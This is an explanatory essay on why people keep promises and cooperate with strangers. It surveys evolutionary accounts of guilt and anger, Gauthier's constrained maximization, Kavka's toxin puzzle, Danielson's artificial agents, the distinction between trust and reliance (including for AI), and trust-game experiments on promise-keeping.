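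The result also depends on how partners react to a first offence. The review *Why humans might help strangers* points out that the model uses an unforgiving form of tit-for-tat. Agents who defect in the first round go on defecting and lose the whole relationship, whereas real people can apologize and start again. If a first offence lost an agent only 2 in future cooperation instead of 17, cooperating would be worthwhile only when the chance of meeting again exceeded one in three, so 16% would not be enough. The guilt that Trivers described makes such repairs possible, which weakens the argument that people should be generous to strangers in case they meet again.

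In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman argues that people cooperate because their psychology is suited to learning and following norms. Two of Zefferman's four sets of simulations reproduced the earlier result, but cooperation in one-shot games did not evolve in the other two, which had a more complex mix of strategies. Delton and Krasnow replied that in those two, defecting was the best opening move even for an agent certain of a long relationship, so an agent lost nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one. They had assumed, as most of their opponents do, that cooperation pays in long relationships, and had asked only what uncertainty adds.

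### Emotions suited to a smaller world

Delton and colleagues' argument works best where strangers often meet again. According to the mismatch account, they once did but no longer do, so honesty and punishment in one-shot interactions are misfires of emotions suited to small groups. If the chance of meeting again used to be 30%, a favour that took 1 unit of effort and might be repaid with 10 brought back 3 on average. If the chance is now 2%, the same favour brings back 0.2, but people's emotions may not have adjusted.

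In *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, Burnham and Johnson (2005) argue that generosity to anonymous strangers is maladaptive, and that the tendencies behind it evolved because they benefited individuals. They were arguing against theorists who explain it by group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete groups of cheats. In *Game theory and human evolution*, Hagen and Hammerstein also criticize explanations based on group selection, in their case selection among the cultural norms of different groups. They conclude that the experiments show the limits of the models of the mind that economists and biologists assume. If the mind contains emotions specialized for group life, those emotions may still operate when an experimenter promises anonymity in writing.

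Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, had already collected evidence against the mismatch account. Strong reciprocity is their term for a willingness to repay kindness and punish unfairness even at a loss. They doubt that encounters with strangers were rare in the past. Where people often move between groups, some partners are about to leave for good, and selection should favour people who can stop cooperating with such partners entirely. They also point out that other primates meet the same individuals repeatedly too, but don't start cooperating by mistake when zoos keep them in unnaturally large groups.

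Fehr and Henrich argue mainly that people respond to the difference between one-shot and repeated dealings. In an experiment where people could contribute to a common fund and punish those who didn't, they contributed 95% of their money when the group stayed together, but only 60% to 70% in one-shot interactions. In another, responders played ten ultimatum games, each with a new proposer. 82% of responders demanded more when proposers could see their past decisions than when those decisions were hidden, and they raised their demands at once. Feelings seem to follow the same pattern. Fehr and Henrich asked 172 students whether they would be angrier at a long-term partner who cheated them or at a stranger who did, and about 80% reported far stronger anger at the partner.

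These findings refute the claim that people can't tell a stranger from a partner, but people may still notice the difference and adjust too little, as a weaker version of the mismatch account holds. Contributions of 60% or more in a one-shot game are far from zero, and a person who is less angry at a stranger may still be angry enough to retaliate. Fehr and Henrich also asked 120 participants whether they had believed the assurances of anonymity and new partners, and 96% said they had. This is evidence against the suggestion that participants secretly expected to meet again, but it is compatible with Delton and colleagues' simulations, in which the evolved agents often cooperated while correctly believing that a game was one-shot.

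Anger also depends on whether it can achieve anything. Fehr and Henrich describe an ultimatum game in which several responders receive the same offer and the proposer loses only if all of them refuse. A lone responder rejected an offer of 20% about 80% of the time. With five responders, each rejected it only 15% of the time, although those who expected all the others to refuse rejected it as often as a lone responder. Evolution can hardly have prepared people for such an odd game, so if anger drives these refusals, it is more flexible than "misfire" suggests. People might have learned some of this flexibility. In *The Evolutionary Foundations of Strong Reciprocity*, Alexander (2005) replies to Fehr and Henrich that strong reciprocity is more likely to come from culture than from biology.

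### Repetition and competition between groups

The comparison with other primates suggests that repeated dealings are not enough to produce human cooperation. In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Efferson, Bernhard, Fehr and colleagues go further and argue that repetition alone can't sustain cooperation even between people who meet again. In their game, the first player can send any part of an endowment to the second, who can then send back any part of hers, and every transfer doubles in value. Players can therefore help a little or a lot, whereas Delton and colleagues' agents could only cooperate or defect.

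Generous players do well in the simulations at first. They begin with large transfers and answer each transfer with a slightly larger one. Once nearly everyone gives close to the maximum, transfers can barely increase, so selection hardly affects how strongly players would respond to smaller ones. That part of their strategy drifts at random until a new kind of player can invade, who gives a little more than stingy partners do and a little less than generous ones. Players who always give back less then displace these newcomers, and cooperation collapses. Having pairs meet 1,000 times instead of 100 makes little difference.

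Competition between groups also failed to sustain much cooperation by itself, unless migration was rare, the richer group was almost certain to win, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. But repetition and group competition together sustained a great deal of cooperation under many conditions, because competition removed groups in which generosity had begun to decay. This worked even though differences between groups accounted for only about 4% to 7% of the total variation in strategies.

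The combined model predicts that people will be generous with members of their own group and guarded with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found this pattern when Ngenika and Perepka people in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea played a one-shot version of the game. First players sent more to members of their own group. Second players tended to raise the level of giving when the first player belonged to their group and to lower it otherwise.

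If moral emotions evolved this way, guilt should be weaker towards outsiders, even when cheating them would be just as secret. The simulations don't test the commitment account directly, because players know nothing about a partner's character and can't refuse a partner. A recognizable conscience therefore can't attract partners.

### Conduct as evidence of character

Some versions of the reputation account come much closer to Frank's theory, because they treat moral behaviour as a signal of what a person will do later. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016), Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand applied this idea to costly punishment, by letting participants pay to reduce the payoff of someone who had been selfish towards another person. Observers then entrusted more money to participants who had punished, and those participants did return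 more. When participants could also show their character by sharing money with someone, punishing was a weaker signal to observers, and fewer people punished.

In the same year, Jordan, Hoffman, Rand and Martin Nowak published *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Participants could help someone at a price, and could find out the exact price before deciding. More of them helped without checking the price when others would learn whether they had checked. Observers trusted people who helped without checking more than those who checked and then helped, and the people who hadn't checked were in fact more trustworthy. A second experiment, which measured how long people took to decide, gave similar results.

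Signalling explains why people punish in public, but people also get angry when nobody is watching. Jordan and Rand suggested in a 2020 paper that people often feel and act as if their reputation were at stake even when it isn't. They showed thousands of anonymous online participants an act of selfishness. Participants reported more outrage, and paid more to punish, when they had no chance to share money with someone else. Even though the participants were anonymous, their responses fit a concern for reputation, because punishment is a more useful signal when no better one is available. If anger works by committing people to retaliate, there is no obvious reason for it to depend on whether they have another way to look good. The experiments studied bystanders, though, and a victim's anger may work differently.

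A signal of this kind need not benefit anyone. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which patient people are more willing to contribute to a joint effort and to repay trust later, so others can judge people's trustworthiness by whether they contribute. The conditions for this to work do not depend on how much the contribution benefits the public. The same reasoning applies to displays of loyalty that produce nothing, which groups may demand even from people who claim to have a good excuse.

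### Cooperating without looking

In *Cooperate without looking* (2015), Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Nowak explain why people should trust a helper less if she checks how much she would lose by helping. They model a relationship in which helping usually takes a small sacrifice but occasionally a very large one. Suppose that each meeting is worth 5 points to the helper before subtracting what she loses by helping, which is 1 point nine times in ten and 20 points the rest of the time. She loses 2.9 points on average, so she comes out 2.1 ahead per meeting. If she can expect four more meetings on average, the rest of the relationship is worth 8.4 points to her.

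A helper who looks at the cost and sees 20 will refuse, because 20 is more than 8.4. Suppose her partner gains 2 whenever she helps and loses 30 whenever she refuses. If she looks, he gains 2 nine times in ten and loses 30 once, an average loss of 1.2 per meeting, so he does better to leave. If she never looks, he gains 2 every time. He should therefore stay only as long as she doesn't look. She has good reason not to, because looking would save her at most 2.9 on average and she would lose the 8.4.

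Not looking works as a commitment device because it keeps the helper from knowing when a betrayal would benefit her. An emotion could have the same effect. Someone who finds the thought of betraying a friend repugnant is unlikely to work out what she would gain from it, and seeing that she doesn't can reassure the friend. This may also be why people dislike hearing a friend weigh up whether to help them.

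### Where the accounts differ

Much of the signalling research is compatible with the commitment account. Frank argued that a long record of honesty is evidence that a person is prone to guilt, which makes past conduct a signal. *Cooperating to show that you care* applies signalling theory to intentions, such as the intention to carry out a threat or keep a promise. A signal is honest if sending it benefits only those who mean it, perhaps because they give up less or gain more by sending it.

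The accounts differ on what the signal reveals. In the model with patient contributors, honest people honor trust because they value the future more. A contribution shows others that they think ahead, and they are reliable as long as cheating would hurt them later. On the commitment account, they are reliable even when cheating would have no later consequences for them. If everyone knows that a dealing is the last and nobody will hear of it, patience gives a trustee no reason to return the 15, but guilt still can. Cooperating without looking has the same limit, because a partner who is about to leave anyway can't punish a helper for looking.

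Only the commitment account requires people to recognize the emotion in others before deciding whether to trust them, and the evidence that they can is mixed. In Frank's experiment with Gilovich and Regan, strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted each other's choices better than chance. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that students could not do this after talking in threes without knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. Frank's players knew about the game and could discuss it, so they may have been judging what their partners said about it rather than their general character. If so, this ability would still help an investor who has just heard a promise, but conscience would be much harder to recognize in ordinary life.

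The table compares what each account predicts, with the signalling theories included under reputation.

| Situation | Commitment account | Reputation account | Mismatch account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is anonymous | Guilt and anger keep most of their force | Both weaken as exposure becomes less likely, but some caution remains | Both persist at a loss, as if the person were still in a small group |
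| An audience is watching | Little change in people with strong guilt or anger | More honesty and more punishment, especially where these are the best signals available | More of both, even if the audience can't affect the person's future |
| Both sides know this is their last encounter | People still keep promises and carry out threats | Both become less common unless others may hear about it | Both often continue, because the emotions don't fully register that the relationship is over |
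| Others can read the emotion beforehand | Necessary, because the emotion pays only if it changes what others do | Helpful but not necessary, though remorse must be believable after a wrong | Not necessary |

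## The case that a reliable disposition is enough without any feeling

An investor mainly wants to know what a trustee will do with his money. A trustee who always returns 15 is as good a partner as one who returns it to avoid feeling guilty, as long as the investor can tell her from a cheat. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that reason alone can lead people to adopt such a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way whether or not they feel anything.

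*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) traces the argument to Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where a character called the Foole sees no reason to keep an agreement once breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes replied that others would let such a person into their agreements only by mistake. Gauthier made this reply precise by comparing two kinds of people. A cheat does whatever benefits him most at the time. A constrained maximizer also wants to do well for herself, but she cooperates with anyone she takes to be like her, even when she could gain by cheating, and defects against everyone else.

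### When the disposition pays

Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than chance but sometimes get it wrong. Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that this matters because a person is more likely to pass for a constrained maximizer if she really is one, and those who pass get more chances to cooperate.

Suppose that a player gets 1 for exploiting a partner, *u*₂ for mutual cooperation, *u*₁ for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained maximizer meets a cheat, the cheat exploits the constrained maximizer with probability *q*. In all other cases both sides defect.

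A constrained maximizer then gets, on average,

*r*[*pu*₂ + (1 − *p*)*u*₁] + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*u*₁,

which simplifies to *u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁. A cheat gets *u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁), because he gains only when he fools a constrained maximizer. Her average is higher than his when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁ / [*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)].

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains from a victim with what two honest people gain from each other. The second reflects what honest people lose to cheats, and it shrinks as cheats become rarer.

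If *u*₁ is 1/3, *u*₂ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers, the two terms are 2 and 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If *p* is exactly three times *q*, say 0.6 and 0.2, both kinds of people average exactly 0.4. The required ratio depends heavily on the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population.

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed |
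|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | about 2.1 |

People may not be translucent enough for this. In the experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, players predicted that about nine in ten of those who cooperated would do so, but they also predicted cooperation from about six in ten of those who cheated. If two cooperators judge each other independently, *p* is about 0.81 and *q* about 0.6, a ratio of only 1.35. With the payoffs in the example, that ratio is too low whatever the share of honest people. It would be high enough only if cheating brought little more than cooperating and most people were honest.

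The formula also takes the share of constrained maximizers, *r*, as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single person entering a population of simple rule-followers who are not making a rational choice. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, nobody has a fixed *r* to calculate with. If nearly everyone else cheats, cheating is the best choice. With 1% constrained maximizers, the ratio would have to exceed 101 for constraint to be the better choice.

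These limits on when the disposition is advantageous would apply equally to a conscience. The calculation does not include guilt, so a machine that kept its agreements, and that others could tell apart from machines that didn't, would meet the condition as well as a person would.

### Intending what one will have no reason to do

A constrained maximizer must be able to intend to do something that will leave her worse off when the time comes, and a rational person may not be able to do this. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink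 the toxin to keep the money.

Most people would be willing to be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that, so you will have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it. Since you can foresee this at midnight, you can't sincerely intend to drink it. Repeating "I will drink that toxin" to yourself doesn't help. You could give yourself a reason by hiring a hitman to kill you if you failed to drink, but the contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis.

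Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. He allows one exception in passing, for someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself. She could promise herself to drink the toxin, and she might keep the promise. She would then earn the million because of a feeling, since the hurt to her pride from breaking her word would be worse for her than the illness from the toxin.

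The same difficulty affects threats. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because leaks or spies would reveal it to the enemy. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and clearly be wrong. Forming the intention seems right, because it will very likely prevent the attack and so will probably never lead to any killing. Yet a rational and morally good leader can't form it, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. A vengeful leader, who wants to punish the attackers no matter how many others are harmed, can form it.

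Kavka suggests that a good leader could hand control of the weapons to people who badly want revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. The threat would be equally credible either way, although only the people would be angry. The leader could also try to make herself willing to retaliate. Kavka compares this to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college in the hope that the other students' habits will rub off on him. The leader would be corrupting herself for a good purpose, and Kavka thinks this could be morally right.

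### Dropping the disposition when the moment comes

Gauthier thought that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects this with an example based on Schelling's work. An armed robber demands that a man open his safe, and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one until he does. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car. The man drinks a drug that makes him briefly but extremely irrational, then tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, because it was rational for the man to take the drug even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

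Parfit returned to the dispute in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). He imagines two men on a desert island who can't deceive each other. The first keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the second his slave, so the second trains himself to ignore all threats, which should keep him free. But in a momentary lapse the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, the second man should refuse and die, because he had good reason to acquire his disposition. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but later held that people need not stick to a disposition once they learn that acquiring it made their lives worse. Parfit replies by supposing that the disposition had already saved the second man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has then made his life better, but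 it would still be absurd for him to die over a coconut.

Parfit points out that the obvious repair would ruin Gauthier's case for keeping promises. The repair is to say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still beneficial. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, because others would otherwise leave them out, but it doesn't always help when the time comes to keep the agreement. Someone who could break a promise quickly and secretly would do better to lose her trustworthiness, if only for long enough to break the promise.

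Binmore made a similar objection in *Playing Fair* (1994). He thought it a fallacy to assume that people can bind themselves to a disposition and that others can see they have done so. A rational agent who is still free to choose when the moment comes will drop the disposition. If she isn't free, she made a binding move before the game started, so the players are no longer in an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

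In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up part of his earlier position and held that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves a person better off than if she had never adopted it. Keeping a promise in the trust game passes this test, because a trustee who returns 15 ends with 15, whereas without her promise the investor would have kept his money and she would have had nothing. Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass, because a responder who threatened to refuse anything under 5, and then refuses an offer of 1, ends up with nothing, although he would have had 1 if he had made no threat. If Gauthier is right, reason alone can support keeping promises, but a person who carries out a failed threat needs some other motive, such as anger.

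Credibility depends less on whether keeping a costly promise is rational than this dispute suggests. Parfit agrees that people who can't deceive others should make themselves trustworthy if they can, and denies only that this makes it rational to keep a promise at a loss. If the trustee keeps her disposition, the investor gets his 15 back whether or not returning it is rational. He therefore needs to know whether she can drop that disposition between taking the money and returning it.

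In practice, a purely self-interested person would find it hard to become someone who reliably keeps promises. Parfit suggests that she might have to persuade herself that keeping promises is rational even when it hurts her. It is hard to believe something just because the belief would be useful, so she might need a hypnotist, who would also have to make her forget the visit. People with a conscience avoid this problem because they never chose to have one, and they can't easily set it aside temporarily.

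### Danielson's artificial agents

Programs can avoid the problem in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that strategies like Gauthier's make better sense as advice to someone designing a player than to someone already in the game. The philosopher Peter Danielson took this approach in *Artificial Morality* (1992), an early attempt to build agents that could cooperate in such games. His agents are computer programs, and each can contain instructions that let other programs read and run it. A program's strategy is a fixed procedure that defines what kind of player it is, so the program has no later chance to reconsider its promise.

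A constrained maximizer turned out to be harder to build than to describe. If one program does whatever its opponent does and the other does the opposite, each waits for the other's move and neither acts. A program that cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate in return may have the same trouble with a copy of itself. Danielson wrote an approximate version that cooperates with its copies, but it can't play against every possible program.

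He also wrote a program called a reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate in return and would defect if the program didn't cooperate. With the payoffs from the earlier example, the main strategies compare as follows.

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
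| Always defects | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Constrained maximizer | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the others in every column. It is a perfectly credible partner for anyone who makes cooperation conditional, including constrained maximizers, and it makes its extra gains by exploiting programs that would cooperate no matter what it did. A person with a conscience would usually feel worse about cheating someone so trusting. Selecting agents that keep credible agreements therefore doesn't necessarily produce agents that treat everyone decently.

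### What a feeling does

Guilt and anger might motivate people to do what they said they would, signal to others that they will do it, and express regard for the person they are dealing with. A disposition without feeling can serve some of these three separate functions more easily than others.

In people, the strongest argument for feelings is that they motivate at the moment of temptation. Someone relying on a plan made last week can easily abandon it after recalculating today, as the toxin puzzle shows. But a trustee with a strong enough conscience will still prefer to return the 15, however often she recalculates.

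But the guilt works here because the trustee minds breaking her word more than she wants the extra 15, and an agent could have that preference without feeling anything. An experiment by Christoph Vanberg (2008) suggests that many people care about keeping promises apart from what the other person expects. A machine that gave enough weight to keeping promises would also return the 15 every time it recalculated. A disposition can therefore motivate an agent, and it is likely to be more stable as one of the agent's goals than as a rule that works against its other goals.

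How well a program can signal its disposition depends more on circumstances. On Frank's theory, feelings are useful signals because people can't easily fake them, whereas a program can print an apology or an angry warning regardless of what it will do next. Others need different evidence of its disposition, perhaps a long record of similar dealings. Programs that can read each other's code might in principle make *p* nearly 1 and *q* nearly 0, which people can't do by reading faces. Without a record or access to the code, an investor has little evidence of how an unfamiliar machine will behave. An unfamiliar person would be only somewhat easier to judge, because people are poor at detecting lies.

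Feelings also give a victim some assurance that a wrong will be repaired. If a trustee keeps the 30 in a weak moment, guilt may bring her back the next day with the investor's share. A machine could follow a rule to pay 15 whenever it discovers that it has broken an agreement, and the investor would get exactly what he was owed. But rules work best for wrongs that the designer foresaw, while people can also feel guilty about injuries that no contract mentions, such as humiliating someone while repaying him in full. Even if a machine could detect such injuries and make amends, it would be unclear whether the victim had any reason to care what the machine thought of him.

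Regard is central to the philosophical distinction between trusting someone and merely relying on them. Annette Baier introduced the distinction in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could rely on him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier thought that trust involves depending on another person's goodwill, which is why its failure can be a betrayal.

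Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) distinguishes trust from reliance by the attitude of the person who trusts. Someone whose car breaks down may be angry, but someone whose friend lets her down feels betrayed. In Holton's view, to trust a person is to rely on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they don't. Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) requires no particular motive on either side. In Hawley's view, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. This explains why people don't distrust colleagues who fail to buy them champagne, since the colleagues never took on an obligation to buy it.

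Mark Ryan applied the distinction between trust and reliance to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He argues that AI can't be an object of trust on accounts that require goodwill, because it has no emotions, or on accounts that require responsibility, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. People can still have well-founded expectations about its performance, but Ryan counts this as reliance. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who build and use it.

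Ryan's conclusion weakens the credibility of machines less than it may seem to. The investor in the trust game needs only a high enough chance of repayment, whether he trusts the trustee or only relies on her. People also accept promises from companies, which have no feelings but can owe money and pay damages. On Hawley's account, the difficult question is whether a machine can take on an obligation at all, and the answer may not depend on whether it has feelings.

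Still, people often want more from a promise than reliability. A friend who keeps her word even when she loses by it shows that she cares about the other person, and if she breaks it, her guilt shows that she still cares. However reliable a disposition is, it can't express this care without some feeling, or at least some concern for the other person. If a machine promises to return 15 to an investor and then keeps all 30, its owner can repay him, but an apology from the machine gives him at most some evidence of what it will do next time.

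## Do people keep promises when breaking them would go unseen?

When a trustee can keep an investor's money without anyone finding out, she has no reputation to protect, so her choice shows whether her promise alone is enough to bind her. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested this in a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. An investor could end the game at once, leaving both players with $5, or trust the trustee. The trustee could then keep $14 and leave the investor with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid the investor $12 on five of its six numbers and nothing on the other. An investor who got nothing couldn't tell whether the trustee had kept the money or the die had come up wrong, a situation economists call hidden action.

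In some sessions, trustees could first write the investor any message they liked. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which both players got $7 if the investor stayed out, which made trusting less attractive.

| Version | Investors who trusted | Trustees who chose to roll |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for staying out, no messages | 56% | 44% |
| $5 for staying out, messages | 74% | 67% |
| $7 for staying out, no messages | 23% | 25% |
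| $7 for staying out, messages | 47% | 49% |

Messages from investors to trustees had no such effect, but trustees' own promises mattered. Across the two versions with trustee messages, 79% of trustees who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who wrote something else or nothing.

These promises were credible. A roll was worth $10 to the investor on average, so trusting paid only if the chance of a roll was above 50% in the first version and above 70% in the second. Without messages, the roll rates were 44% and 25%, so investors who trusted earned less on average than they would have by not trusting. After a promise, the rates were 75% and 83%.

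The experimenters could still find out who had cheated, and trustees might have cared what the experimenters thought. Cary Deck, Maroš Servátka and Steven Tucker repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, so that even the experimenters could not link a decision to a person. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

People also keep promises to strangers outside the laboratory. *Promises on the go* describes a field experiment near a German university cafeteria, where students could take €1 outright or take €4 and promise to pay back €2. Breaking the promise carried no foreseeable penalty, but 63% kept it. In a control group that could return money without promising anything, only 22% did. Some of that difference may reflect who chose to promise, since students who didn't want an obligation could take the €1.

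### Guilt at disappointing someone

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, the motive of avoiding the guilt of letting someone down relative to what they expected. In the trust game at the start, guilt had a fixed cost *g*. Here it grows with the other person's disappointment. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give a simple version of the formula:

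utility = own money − θ × max(expected − received, 0),

where "expected" is what the other person thought they would get, "received" is what they got, and θ is how much the guilty person minds the gap. Their example is a taxi passenger in a foreign country. If her θ is above 1, every dollar she holds back from the expected tip hurts her more than it saves her, so she gives exactly what she thinks the driver expects.

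In the hidden-action game, suppose the trustee thinks the investor expects her to roll with probability *q*. The investor then expects 10*q* dollars and gets nothing if the trustee keeps the money. Keeping the money is worth 14 − 10θ*q* to the trustee and rolling is worth 10, so she rolls if θ*q* is above 0.4.

A trustee whose θ is 0.6 will keep the money if she thinks the investor gives her only an even chance of rolling, because keeping it is then worth 14 − 3 = 11, more than she would get by rolling. Now suppose she promises to roll and thinks that this has raised the investor's estimate to 80%. Keeping the money is now worth only 14 − 4.8 = 9.2, so she rolls. She keeps her promise because she would feel too guilty about disappointing the expectation it raised. This works only if she thinks the investor believes her, so she has less reason to keep a promise to an investor who is known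 to be suspicious.

To test this, Charness and Dufwenberg asked investors what share of trustees would roll, and asked trustees to guess the average answer of investors who had trusted. Trustees who rolled made consistently higher guesses than those who kept the money. In the $5 version with trustee messages, the averages were 73% and 45%.

However, promises changed these guesses too little to explain the behaviour. Trustees who had promised guessed 63% on average, and the others guessed 55%. By the formula, the θ a trustee needs in order to roll therefore falls from about 0.73 to about 0.63. Promisers were 46 percentage points more likely to roll, so for the guesses alone to explain this, nearly half of all trustees would need a θ within that narrow range. It is more likely that promising also affected trustees in some other way, or that honest trustees were more willing to promise.

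Another possible explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Charness and Dufwenberg argue against this by comparing trustees who could write messages with trustees who could only receive them. Among trustees who made similar guesses about what investors expected, the two groups were about equally likely to roll. They also point out that poker players bluff without remorse, because nobody at the table expects the truth. But a trustee who has already decided to roll may assume that investors expected it. Her guess would then be a result of her decision and couldn't explain it.

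### Switching partners after the promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two motives. In Jena, 192 students exchanged short messages in pairs, knowing that one of them would later choose between keeping €14 and rolling the die for the other. Most promised each other that they would roll. Vanberg then gave half of the choosers a new partner and let them read the messages this person had exchanged with someone else. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched.

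A partner who had received a promise therefore expected about the same whether or not it came from the chooser, and choosers understood this. Choosers who had promised rolled 73% of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time for a partner who had received someone else's promise. The rate for partners who had received no promise was 52%, hardly lower. If choosers had cared only about not disappointing people, they would have honoured a stranger's promise as readily as their own.

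Vanberg notes that this result is not evidence against guilt, since people may feel guilty about breaking their word as well as about disappointing someone. The experiment helps show what triggers guilt. On the commitment account, guilt about breaking one's word would be more useful than guilt about disappointing someone, because speakers can make themselves liable to it just by promising, and it protects listeners whether or not they believe the promise.

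However, the result depends on the kind of promise. *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) applied Vanberg's method to the original hidden-action game with 226 students in Rome. Only the trustee could send a message. The table shows how often people rolled in the two experiments.

| Did the chooser promise? | Partner | Vanberg | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
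| Yes | The original partner | 73% | 74% |
| Yes | New, promised a roll by someone else | 54% | 70% |
| Yes | New, promised nothing | 52% | 59% |
| No | The original partner | 52% | 29% |
| No | New, promised a roll by someone else | 54% | 31% |
| No | New, promised nothing | 56% | 39% |

In Rome, trustees who had made a promise treated a stranger's promise almost like their own, and they rolled significantly less often for investors who had received no promise. Guilt aversion predicts this result, but Vanberg found the opposite. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the two-way messages in Jena were informal agreements, in which each person promised because the other did, and that people feel bound by an agreement whatever anyone expects. The students in the two experiments also came from different countries, so the type of communication may not fully explain the different results.

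The Rome figures also suggest that promises reveal character. When the new partner had been promised nothing, trustees who had made a promise to somebody else still rolled 59% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had made none. The gap probably reflects a difference between people who make promises and people who don't. Ismayilov and Potters have argued that this difference explains the whole effect, and that promising doesn't make anyone more trustworthy. Vanberg's results count against that conclusion, because people who had promised were no more generous to strangers than people who hadn't. Promises may have revealed less about character in Jena because they were more common there, appearing in about 79% of messages, compared with 47% in Rome.

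### Changing what the other person expects

Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) tested guilt aversion by asking recipients what they expected to get and showing the answers to the people who would decide how much to give. If people give to avoid feeling guilty about disappointing others, those who saw high expectations should have given more. The correlation between what recipients expected and how generously they were treated was close to zero in all three experiments, none of which involved promises.

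Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied what investors expected while holding the promise constant. Their 280 students in Los Angeles played a trust game in which the trustee could give the investor up to $12, but only if a random device allowed it. After the investor had decided to trust, both players learned whether the device was reliable, with a five in six chance of allowing payment, or unreliable, with a one in six chance. An investor who was sure of the trustee's honesty would expect $10 in the first case and $2 in the second. Trustees decided what to give in each case if the device allowed payment, so they were equally free to keep their word in both.

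Trustees who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. Among trustees who had made no promise, the difference between devices was not significant. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people mind disappointing an expectation mainly when their own promise supports it, which would also explain why Ellingsen and colleagues found no effect.

Promisers gave only 60 cents (about 8%) less when an investor expected $2 rather than $10. Reluctance to disappoint the investor therefore seems to be a minor reason people keep promises. Trustees who promised gave $2.16 more than those who didn't, but that gap combines the effect of promising with differences between the people who chose to promise and those who didn't.

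Later work has not settled whether people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing others' expectations or because they gave their word. *Guilt aversion and moral commitment* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kleinknecht's 2019 replication of Vanberg's experiment found guilt aversion, which Vanberg had not. The paper's own experiment, with 384 students, varied the chance of a switch between 25% and 75%. Recipients of a promise could expect more when a switch was unlikely, so this changed expectations without changing what anyone had said. Men were more sensitive to expectations, and women to having given their word. Earlier studies disagree about these sex differences, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

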